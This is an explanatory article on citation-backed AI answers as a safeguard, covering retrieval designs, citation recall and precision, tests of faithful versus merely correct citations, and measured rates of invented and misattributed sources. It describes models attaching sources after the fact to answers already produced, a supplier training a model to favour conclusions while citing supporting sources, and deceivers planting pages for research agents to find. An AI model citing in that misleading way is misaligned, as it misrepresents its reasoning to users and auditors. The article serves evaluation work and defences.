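# Source-traceable outputs as a safeguard in AI research and reasoning tools

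## What a source-traceable answer is, and why it was proposed as a safeguard

A source-traceable output is an AI answer that gives a source for each factual claim, so that readers can open the source and check the claim. Several widely used AI products now aim to give roughly this kind of answer. The practice is meant to catch errors, and some researchers hope it will also make AI tools harder to use for deception and other harm.

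A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and its competitors, learns from an enormous body of text to predict which words come next, and it produces its answers by the same kind of prediction. This process keeps no record of which document supplied which fact. A model working alone can therefore give a correct date that can't be traced to a source, or a wrong date in the same confident tone. Developers often respond by connecting the model to a search system. In one common design, retrieval-augmented generation, the model receives documents found by search and writes its answer from them, so it at least has a specific text to cite.

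A deep research agent runs many searches by itself and writes a long report with citations. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues describe how the agent sends a query, takes in the results and sends another query until it arrives at an answer; in training, a single attempt at a question often takes hundreds of searches. When OpenAI launched its version, it promised in *Introducing deep research* (2025) that every output would be "fully documented, with clear citations". By October 2026 ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity all had research modes, and TWiT.tv's *Is AI Deep Research Worth the Wait?* (2026) compared the four on one complicated question.

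These agents are a type of epistemic AI tool, which developers build to help people find out what is true. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* (Qureshi, 2025), an article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives fact-checkers and forecasting systems as examples.

### One answer, with and without sources

Suppose someone asks about OpenAI's deep research and gets this reply:

OpenAI launched deep research in February 2025. It takes 5 to 30 minutes to produce a report. Users can restrict searches to sites they trust. Subscribers to the Pro plan get 100 queries a month.

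All four statements look equally solid. A source-traceable version attaches a place to each of them.

| Claim | Source attached | What a reader finds there |
|---|---|---|
| Launched in February 2025 | OpenAI's announcement, date line | February 2, 2025 |
| 5 to 30 minutes per report | Same page, instructions for use | The same figures |
| Searches restricted to trusted sites | Same page, update note | The option exists, but dates from February 2026 |
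| 100 queries a month on the Pro plan | Same page, section on access | 100 at launch; a later note on the page raises it to 250 |

The last row shows how a genuine citation can mislead. The source's passage on access supports the claim of 100 queries, but that claim went out of date in April 2025. The sourced answer contains the same error as the plain one, though a reader with the link can find it in a minute instead of redoing the research.

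Writers on this subject call the trail from a claim back to its evidence its *provenance*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions* uses the word differently, to mean whether a text came from an AI system. It suggests that AI companies let search engines index records of what their models wrote, so that an exact match would appear at the top of the results under a label such as "ChatGPT Record". A reader can learn from such a mark, if it survives, what produced a sentence but not whether the sentence is true, because a model can write an accurate, well-sourced paragraph and a person can invent a footnote.

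### The dual-use worry

Qureshi raises the objection that tools that improve reasoning also help people with harmful goals, because anyone who understands the world better gets better at achieving their goals. A group with good forecasting tools could outmanoeuvre groups without them and, in the extreme case, seize power.

Qureshi replies that few people are truly malicious, and that most harmful decisions come from misreading a situation, failing to foresee consequences, or missing a settlement that would have been less harmful to everyone. Better tools would help with all of these. Qureshi offers this as a guess, and it is a reasonable one about the average user. But if one user in ten thousand can do great damage, the good intentions of the rest do not undo it. This is presumably why Qureshi also tells builders to weigh the misuse risks of each tool separately and to make such tools widely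 available.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society might handle advanced AI, promotes forecasting and intelligence-gathering tools but shares the worry. In *Design sketches* (2026), it calls them "double-edged swords" and accepts that they could empower "unsavoury actors" more than society at large. It expects the overall effect to be positive but describes this as a judgement call. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats advanced AI systems in general as favouring neither attack nor defence, with some notable exceptions.

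The question is then whether a design feature can create such an exception. Trying to create one this way is an instance of *differential technology development*, the strategy of influencing the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) applies the strategy to the designs underneath AI products as well as to the products themselves. It mentions designs with better data provenance as a candidate because they make claims easier to trace.

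### The case for traceability

Lukas Finnveden offers a standard for judging such a feature in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). He wants AI's ability to persuade people of true things to be high relative to its ability to persuade people of anything, which he calls *asymmetric persuasion*. A model that only becomes more eloquent gets better at both, so the ratio between them may not improve.

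Finnveden suggests that people could become more sceptical of unsupported AI statements while still believing those backed by an argument broken into steps, some of which somebody has spot-checked. He was writing about methods for supervising AI systems, but the same reasoning applies to citations, a related and more modest method. If listeners discount unsupported claims, speakers can regain trust by producing evidence, which is easier when their claims are true.

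Forethought's most detailed proposal along these lines is *provenance tracing*, one of five technologies in its *Design Sketches* (2025). A reader who meets a claim in a news article, a research paper or an AI answer could look up the chain of citations behind it, the original data, the assumptions behind the method, and a reliability score for each link. Software would first break a document into single claims and label each as new or borrowed, and as fact or opinion. It would then follow the citations backwards, inferring likely connections where an author gave none. A scoring step would check for weak sources, conflicts of interest and groups of papers that cite one another in a circle. Public databases would store assessments of frequently cited sources so that nobody had to repeat the work.

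Software can trace a claim in an AI answer back through the model only if the model's design allows it. Forethought thinks retrieval-augmented generation makes this easy. For other AI outputs, it suggests treating any that provide no sources as weak sources and giving them little trust. Developers who wanted people to believe their systems would then have a reason to make the outputs auditable.

Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle to building this, but notes that errors could accumulate when one model's judgement feeds into another's, and that the system makes most sense at a scale that is hard to reach when starting from scratch. Parts of it could be built sooner, such as a "does the paper actually say that?" button that would show a claim beside the passage it cites. Google DeepMind has since released a tool of this kind, the Citation Checker for scientists, which Mazumdar, Willmore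 and colleagues (2026) present in *Google Antigravity*.

How widely such checking can be used depends on its cost. For a related tool that would flag misleading rhetoric, including misrepresented citations, Forethought assumed a person who reads 30 pages an hour at 20 sentences a page, and five model calls of 1,000 tokens (word fragments) each for every sentence. That comes to 3 million tokens an hour, which in late 2025 would have cost at least one dollar and perhaps tens or hundreds. Few people would pay this for everything they read, but the cost is trivial for a government briefing or an article with a million readers.

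Forethought expects the larger benefit to come from changing what people dare to publish. It distinguishes two *equilibria*, or social states that tend to sustain themselves. In a high-honesty equilibrium, most public information is honest, people disapprove of lying, and suspicious claims are often worth investigating. In a low-honesty equilibrium, people benefit from lying and do it so often that nobody punishes it seriously.

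A small calculation makes the argument explicit. Let *g* be what a speaker gains from a false claim, *p* the probability that the audience finds out, and *L* what exposure then costs the speaker. The false claim pays when

*g* > *p* × *L*.

Easy provenance checks directly raise *p*, the chance that a lie is exposed. Over time they may also raise *L*, the liar's loss from exposure, because a lie does more damage to its author where lies are rare. This second effect could move a society from one equilibrium to the other. A small improvement in checking might still change nothing, because where *L* is close to zero, even certain exposure deters nobody. Forethought's description of the honest state covers information from "non-anonymous actors", and this qualification matters because an anonymous account has little reputation to lose.

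Forethought's later essay *The good, the bad and the ugly* imagines, in a footnote, people using provenance tracing by default. In this scenario, politicians adapt by choosing subtler language, but the net effect is still strongly positive because "it's hard to fake provenance". Forethought calls the technology "inherently defence-favoured". This is the strongest claim anyone at Forethought makes for traceability as a safeguard, but it has little support. Forethought describes the scenario as a very simplistic sketch and says at the end of the footnote that it has not explored the area deeply.

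The claim that citations are hard to fake is partly true. Inventing a journal article takes seconds, but inventing one that would survive a search of the journal's archive is much harder. A citation is therefore hard to fake only if somebody does that search.

### Two kinds of misuse

A less hopeful view is that citations make a tool reliable for honest users but do not stop someone determined to misuse it. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) fits this view rather well. In its section on privacy risks, it explains that the agent gathers information across many sites to produce "detailed and cited reports". Addresses, family ties and past activities that reveal little when scattered across the web can together give a full picture of a person's life, which somebody could misuse. To counter this risk, OpenAI lists training the model to refuse requests for private information, a blocklist,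 and monitoring for abuse, but not citations. It presents reliance on online sources as a remedy for a different problem, *hallucination*, the tendency of models to state things that are false.

This evidence and Forethought's argument are compatible, because they concern different misusers. Some misusers, such as a campaign worker who publishes invented statistics or a company that passes off advertising as research, want to deceive an audience, and traceability helps that audience check their claims. Others want the information for themselves. A stalker looking for a home address isn't trying to convince anyone and makes no public statement that could damage their reputation. The terms *p* and *L* in the inequality above don't apply, because there is no lie. A link to the page where the address appears even helps the stalker confirm that the address is current.

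The malicious uses that Forethought lists in *The good, the bad and the ugly* include some that need an audience, such as automated propaganda and content that casts doubt on trustworthy institutions. They also include surveillance, which needs no audience because a state that monitors its citizens wants accurate information for its own use. Many real cases would combine the two kinds. A fraudster might use a research agent to collect correct details about a victim's bank and relatives, then write a deceptive message that cites nothing. Traceability could matter only at the second stage, and only if the victim had come to expect sources from strangers.

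The deceiver may also be whoever supplies the tool. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns that someone with an agenda could build a tool that looks neutral and use it to steer its users. Forethought expects this to get easier as AI takes over software development, because building a good tool will depend less on editorial judgement, which responsible groups tend to have more of, and more on computing power, which anyone can buy. It therefore wants tools that outsiders can audit, with a record they can inspect when people dispute whether a tool deserves trust.

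### What the safeguard needs

Even against someone who deceives an audience, traceability works only if the citations are accurate, among other conditions. A fabricated citation names a work, case or web address that never existed. A misattributed claim is cited to a real source that does not contain the claim. This error is harder to spot because the link opens and the title looks right.

The sources also have to be reliable, because an answer can repeat a rumour accurately and cite it correctly. When OpenAI launched deep research, it acknowledged that the tool might struggle to tell authoritative information from rumours. A deceiver can exploit that weakness by planting a page for the agent to find.

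The links also have to survive copying. People rarely see a deceptive text in the tool that produced it. They usually see it in a post, a leaflet or a forwarded message, and whoever put it there could easily have deleted the citations. Forethought's suggestion about weak sources is therefore very important to the argument, because a deceiver loses nothing by removing a source unless readers trust a claim less when its source is missing.

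Finally, somebody has to check the sources. Not every reader needs to, since a journalist, a political opponent or a piece of software can check for thousands of others, and the prospect of being checked may deter a liar. But if nobody checks, citations could make matters worse. Shortly after deep research appeared, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) warned on his blog that a long, polished report with references can make such a tool seem as capable as a researcher with a doctorate, which it was not. One reader of Forethought's later essay commented that checking is most of the practical work of collective knowledge, and that getting people to want accuracy may be the larger task.

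The same conditions have a different effect when a misuser wants the information for themselves. Accurate citations and sound sources make the tool more useful to that person. Copying does not matter because the misuser does not need to pass the answer on, and the misuser has the strongest motive to check it.

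## How an AI system attaches a source to a claim

An AI system can attach a source to a claim in at least four ways. The model can write the reference from memory, using patterns that training stored in its parameters (the numbers that determine its output). It can receive documents and cite them as it writes. The system can run a separate search for sources after the text is finished. An interface can also return exact pointers into documents that a developer supplied.

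| Design | What goes in | What comes out | What the design guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citing from memory | The question | Text in the form of a citation | Nothing |
| Citing while writing | The question and numbered passages | An answer containing passage numbers | The passages exist, and software can reject a number that matches none of them |
| Adding sources afterwards | A finished answer and a collection to search | The same answer with passages attached | The attached passages exist |
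| Returning exact pointers | The question and the supplied documents | An answer with quotations and their locations | Each pointer leads to a real place in a supplied document |

None of these designs guarantees that the source supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests separately whether a link works and whether the linked page supports the claim.

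### What each design does

A model that cites from memory generates the author, title and year as it does any other text, so it can produce a plausible reference to a document that does not exist. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2023), in *Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?*, observed that models such as Meta's Galactica, which was meant for scientific text, often cited documents that did not exist or did not support the statement. Training texts are rarely labeled with their source, and an article's references cover only what its author borrowed from others. Shaier and colleagues proposed training models on text together with its source, so that they could learn to produce both.

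Retrieval-augmented generation gives the model real text to cite. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, tested a simple version with ChatGPT. For each factual question, a search program picked five 100-word passages from Wikipedia and numbered them. ChatGPT received the passages, an instruction to cite them and two sample answers, and wrote its own answer with passage numbers in brackets. The model predicts these numbers along with the rest of the text, so it can still cite the wrong passage. The cited passages fully supported 74% of ChatGPT's statements on these questions, and 51% on how and why questions from Reddit, where the passages came from the wider web.

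Deep research agents cite web addresses instead of choosing from a short numbered list, which makes it easier for them to invent a source. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared the addresses that three such agents cited with a log of the pages each agent had retrieved, and discarded any address that was not in the log.

Gao and colleagues also tried adding sources after the answer was written. ChatGPT answered the factual questions without any documents, and a program then attached to each statement the closest match among 100 retrieved passages. The answers contained almost as many of the expected facts as before (38% against 40%), but the share of supported statements fell from 74% to 27%. ChatGPT's sentences were often correct but resembled none of the passages, which made them hard to match.

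Later methods seem to do better. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena and Gaur, 2025) compared both approaches on four datasets and found that adding or verifying citations after drafting covered more claims, with competitive correctness. Citing while writing was more precise but slower. Search quality mattered most in both cases.

Developers can use an interface to link each citation to its source. Anthropic says in *Citations*, its documentation of a feature for developers who build on its model Claude, that citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". The developer supplies either PDFs or plain text, which Anthropic's software splits into sentences, or text already divided into blocks. Claude marks its citations in a standard format as it writes, and Anthropic's software converts each mark into a quotation and a location. The location is a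 character range for plain text, a page range for a PDF, or a range of blocks, according to Spring's *Class Citation*, the reference page of a programming library that supports the feature.

Willison compares the feature with Deterministic Quoting, in which software copies quotations directly from the source so the model can't alter them. Willison also points out that the developer still has to build the search that finds the right documents.

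The guarantee covers only the location of the cited text. Suppose a hospital supplies a trial report with the sentence "The drug did not lower mortality", and the model writes that the drug lowered mortality. A pointer to that sentence would still be valid, though a reader who sees the quotation next to the claim would notice the contradiction at once. The feature also does not guarantee a source for every claim. Anthropic warns that a prompt asking only for JSON, a data format, may produce few citations or none. In Anthropic's tests, the feature cited more completely and accurately than a model that was only instructed to cite.

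Software can also check quotations that a model writes out itself. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) reports results for nine models required to back clinical claims with exact quotations. With GPT-5.4, 98% of claims had a citation that passed the check for exact wording. With the older GPT-4.1 mini, the figure was 34%, or 63% under the most generous rule for matching citations to claims. The check confirms only that the words are in the document, so a reader still has to judge whether they support the claim.

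### Citation recall and citation precision

A citation can fail its reader by being absent or by being wrong, and Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined a measure for each. *Citation recall* is the share of claims needing a source that their citations fully support:

recall = fully supported claims / claims that need a source.

*Citation precision* is the share of citations that support their claim:

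precision = (*F* + *P*) / *N*.

Here *N* is the number of citations in the answer, and *F* is the number that fully support their claim on their own. *P* is the number that support part of a claim, counted only when all the citations for that claim together support the whole claim and none does so alone. Liu and colleagues give the example of the claim that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol. If one source supports only the first effect and another only the second, both citations count toward *P*.

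Human annotators made these judgements, treating each sentence as one claim. Liu and colleagues wanted a source for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because a statement that seems obvious may be wrong or not obvious to every reader.

Take an answer with five claims that need sources. Claim A has two citations that each support it, and B and C have one supporting citation each. D has two citations that do not support it, and E has none. Citations support three of the five claims, and four of the six citations do their job:

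recall = 3/5 = 60%

precision = 4/6 ≈ 67%

Deleting D's two citations would raise precision to 4/4 and leave recall at 3/5, so a system can improve its precision without supporting any more claims. Liu and colleagues note that citing every page on the web for every claim would give high recall and low precision. They therefore also report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. With D's citations included, F1 in the example is about 0.63.

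Gao and colleagues replaced the annotators with a natural language inference model, a program that decides whether one text follows from another. They also set a stricter test for precision. A citation counts only if the claim's citations together fully support the claim and the citation is not "irrelevant". A citation is irrelevant if it can't support the claim alone and the other citations support the claim just as well without it.

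The five-claim example scores the same under this test, but the cycling sentence can score very differently. Suppose it has a third source, which also confirms only the benefit for the heart. All three citations count under Liu and colleagues' rule, but only the cholesterol citation counts under Gao and colleagues' rule, because removing either heart source would leave the sentence equally well supported. Precision therefore falls from 3/3 to 1/3. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their test wrongly penalises such citations, but they kept it because no model available to them could reliably recognise partial support.

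An answer can score high on both recall and precision and still omit most of the facts it should contain. When Gao and colleagues used the first two sentences of the top search result as the answer and cited that result, recall and precision both reached 99%, but the answers contained only 19% of the expected facts.

### Correct citations and faithful ones

Recall and precision compare a claim with its source, but they don't show whether the model used that source to arrive at the claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024), a paper on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), calls a citation *correct* if the document supports the statement. To be *faithful*, the citation must also point to a document that the system retrieved and that influenced the statement.

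Wallat and colleagues use the term *post-rationalisation* for a model attaching a source to an answer it already had. Asked for the capital of Germany, for example, a model may take "Berlin" from a passage and cite that passage, or it may produce "Berlin" from memory and then attach the same passage because it supports the answer. The two answers look identical. A system that searches for sources only after completing its answer is unfaithful by design, while one that cites as it writes may or may not be faithful.

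Wallat and colleagues tested this on Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer from documents. The model first answered each question from five passages. The researchers then copied a short phrase from its answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage and asked again. The phrase added no real evidence, so a model that cites by content should ignore it. Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage came from a random document. The rate was 57% for relevant passages the model had not cited before, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else.

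These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because they describe one model from 2024 and the experiment had no control to show how often the model would have cited the same passage without the added phrase. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When the model had already cited a passage for something else, it always cited that passage in the control too, which makes the earlier 55% hard to interpret.

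For relevant passages that the model had not cited before, the control rate is zero by definition, so the added words must have caused any change. Adding them moved the citation for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on questions about other web text. In one case, Khan and Bhuyan copied four words into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model still correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, but cited the cartoon instead of the article on Ledger. The two studies differ in the model, the choice of phrase and the scoring, so the lower rates do not prove that models have improved.

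Both studies show that stray words can shift a citation to the wrong passage, but this doesn't quite prove that the original citation was unfaithful. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tests more directly where a claim came from by changing the facts in the passages. If the passages give a year as 2016, software replaces it everywhere with a false year and runs the question again. The new answer shows whether the model took the year from the passages (the false year) or from memory (2016).

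In six open models with up to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of claims came from memory. The rate depends on how implausible the false year is. For Qwen2.5-14B, it was 8.5% when the year was 2 to 5 years off and 17.6% when it was 120 to 200 years off. In the four larger models, at least 89% of the claims from memory still carried a citation. The test covers only claims that contain a number, and larger models may behave differently.

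Abbas and colleagues then tested whether an automatic support checker could pick out the claims a model had made from memory, and it did no better than chance. They explain that a model answering from memory chooses a passage that agrees with its answer. This is a good explanation for ordinary use, where the passage and the model's memory usually agree, but it doesn't fit the experiment. The researchers had removed the true year from the passages, so the cited passage contradicted the claim. An attentive human reader would have noticed this, but the checker did not. In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5-14B handled the conflict better, giving both years and noting that the source appeared to be wrong.

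van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside one model, Llama-3.1-8B, by transferring intermediate results from one run to another and watching whether the model still cited. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name, such as Uganda, appeared in both the question and the document. When van Dort and Heuss amplified the components involved, the model supplied more than 90% of the citations it had previously left out, and its answers hardly changed. This suggests that citing and answering can run as partly separate processes, at least in this model and with very short documents.

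Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, though the test could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more. Some training now rewards citations directly. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave citation quality a weight of one fifth in the reward for their deep research agent. That score compares claims with the cited sources, so rewarding it may make citations more correct without making them more faithful.

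A correct but unfaithful citation still gives an outside reader most of what they need. Shaier and colleagues argue that a source lets people verify an answer even if the model did not base the answer on it, and this seems right. Anyone who opens the passage on Berlin can confirm the claim, however the model arrived at it. The chance of catching a lie therefore depends on whether citations are correct, and faithfulness adds little to it.

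A citation implies that the system read the evidence and then drew a conclusion. If the conclusion came first, the citation misrepresents how the system reached its answer. The model may have ignored passages that disagreed, and correcting the source may leave the answer unchanged. This is a more serious problem for someone auditing the tool itself. Forethought warns about suppliers with an agenda, and such a supplier could train a model to favour certain conclusions and attach a supporting source to each. Every citation would pass a test of correctness, and only a test of faithfulness would reveal that the sources had not shaped the conclusions.

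### Where errors enter a deep research system

In a deep research system, several agents usually pass text to one another, and a claim can lose its source at any point. Hirsch and colleagues traced these losses in three open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent, and TrajectoryKit. In each, a searcher extracts or summarises web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the report. AI-Q also has a planner that drafts the outline, and MS-Agent has a reporter that writes the chapters.

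The researchers sampled sentences from each stage on 20 research questions. An LLM judge (a language model that decides whether a source supports a claim) compared each sentence with the text that the stage had received, and looked for four kinds of mistake:

- **Hallucination:** the input does not fully support the sentence.
- **Uncited input reliance:** the sentence depends on material that arrived without a source.
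- **Uncited output:** the material had a source, but the sentence has none.
- **Insufficient citations:** the sentence has some of the sources it needs but not all.

The judge's verdict matched the human annotators' on 76% of 50 sentences from AI-Q, so small differences in the results below mean little. A dash means that Hirsch and colleagues traced no errors in the final reports to that stage.

| System | Stage | Sampled outputs with a mistake | Share of final-report errors that began there |
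|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Searcher, excerpts | 3.8% | – |
| AI-Q | Searcher, summaries | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| AI-Q | Planner | 22.0% | – |
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, excerpts | 6.4% | – |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, summaries | 0.9% | – |
| MS-Agent | Researcher | 46.6% | – |
| MS-Agent | Reporter | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | 16.8% | 52.6% |
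| TrajectoryKit | Searcher, summaries | 14.9% | – |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | 50.0% | – |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | 92.5% | 100% |

The systems made the fewest mistakes when they handled one page at a time. MS-Agent's searcher summarises single pages and rarely made mistakes. AI-Q's searcher combines all the results of a query into one summary, and most of its sampled sentences contained a mistake.

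AI-Q's researcher had the highest error rate of its components, yet most errors in the final reports were traced to the orchestrator. One reason is that many of the researcher's notes never reach the report. Another is that the tracing works backwards from the report and stops at the first stage where it finds a mistake, so when the orchestrator mishandles an already faulty note, the error is attributed entirely to the orchestrator.

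The systems made different kinds of mistakes. In AI-Q, about 70% of the orchestrator's errors were citation errors, and the rest were hallucinations. In MS-Agent, 99% were citation errors, and some reports cited the internal numbers of the reporter's notes instead of web pages. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors in final reports were hallucinations, often a precise but invented statistic attached to a source that did not contain it. TrajectoryKit runs one small model at every stage, while AI-Q and MS-Agent give the orchestrator a stronger model than most other stages. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that model strength explains the difference, but they did not test this by swapping the models.

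They tested two fixes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One replaced the researcher's notes with excerpts from the cited pages, and the other told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. Each fix raised recall from about 65% to 70%. Precision rose from 88% to 94% with the excerpts and to 91% with the instruction. The standard errors for recall were three to four points, so the gain in recall could be due to chance. The evidence that excerpts improve precision is somewhat stronger.

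## How often the cited source exists and supports the claim

AI tools that search the web now invent only a small share of the sources they cite. More often, they cite a real page that does not support the claim. Published estimates of this error range from about a tenth of citations to more than half, partly because the tools differ and partly because researchers count errors differently.

### Links that do not open

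Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested more than 200,000 web addresses that AI systems had supplied as sources. They report that 5–18% did not open and 3–13% had probably never existed. The second range covers only ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which supplied about 23,300 of the addresses when answering the 100 research questions in *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025).

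Rao and colleagues used a program to separate dead links from invented ones. It requested each address and marked it as failed if the server did not respond or returned an error other than "access refused", which many scientific publishers send to automated visitors. When the researchers opened a sample of refused pages in a real browser, 99.7% belonged to working sites. The program then looked up each failed address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They counted an address as dead if the archive held a copy, since the page had once existed, and as invented if it held none.

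| System | Addresses | Did not open | Counted as invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
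| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

The archive lookup can go wrong because the archive does not hold every page. If a model cites a parish newsletter that the parish later takes down, and the archive never copied it, a real source looks invented. Rao and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, but this error pushes them up. The opposite error is also possible, since some sites return a normal-looking page for any address, which makes an invented address pass as real. The true shares could therefore be somewhat higher or lower than those in the table.

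About 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research had an archived copy, which suggests that the agent found real pages through an out-of-date index. The four GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models had between 18 and 35 dead links each, and none of those links had an archived copy. If the pages had once existed, a few would probably have been archived, so these models more likely made the addresses up.

Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent a larger share of the web addresses they cite than models with ordinary search do (10.7% against 4.8%). But the comparison includes only two agents, and Google's supplied almost three quarters of their addresses. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, less than the average for models with ordinary search.

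The other addresses, about 168,000, come from three later models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The models answered questions written by experts in 32 fields, and 8.2% of the addresses did not open. Failures were most common in theology (11.4%) and least common in business (5.4%). Claude's failure rate reached 17.4% in medicine. Rao and colleagues took these addresses from the records of the models' search tools, so the failure rates partly reflect the search engines as well as the models' citing.

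They also released *urlhealth*, an 83-line program that checks whether a link works and whether the archive has a copy. Three models could use it while answering 435 questions and replace bad links before finishing. The share of links that did not open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These results leave out the 10–20% of the models' proposed addresses that urlhealth could not classify, usually because a site blocked it. A browser check of 600 of these found that 11% were dead, so one or two more links in every hundred may be broken. The remedy also needs a capable model. GPT-5 nano called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links still failed.

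Fabricated links are thus the easiest citation failure to expose, because a short program can find most of them with almost no effort. But urlhealth tests only whether a page exists. A model that replaces a dead link with a live one may link to a page unrelated to the claim, and the experiment did not measure how often that happened.

### References to papers and laws

A citation can also name a paper or statute without linking to it, and early models often made these up. Rao and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder in which 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely made up.

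*Citing Less Critically* (2026) asked six models for references to fit 63,944 passages, and then searched for each reference in Dimensions, a large database of publications. The search found 70.5% of the references from GPT-5.1 but only 39.5% of those from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. A missing match does not prove invention, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 look up 100 unmatched titles from each model on the web:

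| What the unmatched title was | GPT-5.1 | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| A real work that the search had missed | 21% | 3% |
| A real work under a wrong title | 51% | 24% |
| An invention | 28% | 73% |

The paper adds the last two rows together and calls 79% of GPT-5.1's unmatched titles hallucinations, but only the last row, at 28%, counts fabricated citations. Those fabricated citations make up roughly 8% of all the references GPT-5.1 produced, compared with more than 40% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

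The newest models do much better, at least on one task. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, had 33 models cite sections of statutes from memory and checked each section against the statute book. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of the 4,940 sections it cited, and its predecessor, Fable 5.1, invented none of 6,157. The best version of Gemini 4 on this test invented one of 3,692, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra invented 0.2%. Several small open models did far worse even with a search tool available, because they seldom used it. Qwen3-8B, for example, invented 19.2%.

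Checking whether a cited section exists is a lenient test for statutes. Sections are numbered consecutively, so a model that knows a law's name can usually cite a real section by guessing a number within the law's range, whereas it cannot easily guess the title of a real paper. The check also does not show whether the section contains the rule the model attributed to it.

Refusing to answer can also improve a model's record. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models without web search, Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate across all responses, but it answered only about half the time. Declining is sensible when a model does not know the answer, but the resulting rate cannot be compared directly with that of a model that always answers. The study also found that locating a real paper and describing it correctly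 are separate skills. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced as many verifiable references as Claude Opus 4.6 but named the right authors less than half as often.

More reasoning before answering also seems to make references more verifiable, according to the title of *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026). Giving the model a list to choose from works better still. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models picked about ten references from a list of papers they were given. None of the eleven models invented more than 1.2% of its references, and five, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, invented none.

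### Real sources that do not support the claim

Rates of misattributed claims are higher and less certain. In 2023, human annotators working for Liu and colleagues found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences from four AI search engines. Later tests, most of which use an LLM judge, cover systems from 2025 and the first half of 2026, so they do not include Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

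Onweller and colleagues gave 14 models a web search tool and asked for reports with citations. For the eleven commercial models, 94–100% of the links worked, and a judge found 81–96% of the cited pages relevant to the claim. A second judge compared the facts, numbers and dates in each claim with the page and found that the page supported the claim only 39–77% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did best (77%), followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 (69%) and GPT-5.2 (59%). Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 both scored about 48%, and GPT-5 Mini scored lowest of the commercial models (39%). The three open models ranged from 24% to 51%, but most of their attempts produced no usable citations.

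It is unclear how many questions each model answered. Onweller and colleagues mention 130, but each model's success rate is a multiple of one thirtieth, such as 83.3% or 96.7%, values that are impossible with 130 questions. Each model probably answered about 30. That is enough to show a large gap between how often links work and how often sources support the claims, but not to rank models that are a few points apart.

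Their strict scoring also lowers the numbers. The judge gives no credit if a fact is contradicted, missing or uncertain. It checks each cited page separately, so if two sources each support half of a sentence, as in the cycling example, both citations can fail. A citation at the end of a passage is also checked against every uncited sentence before it in that passage, including sentences it may not have been meant to cover.

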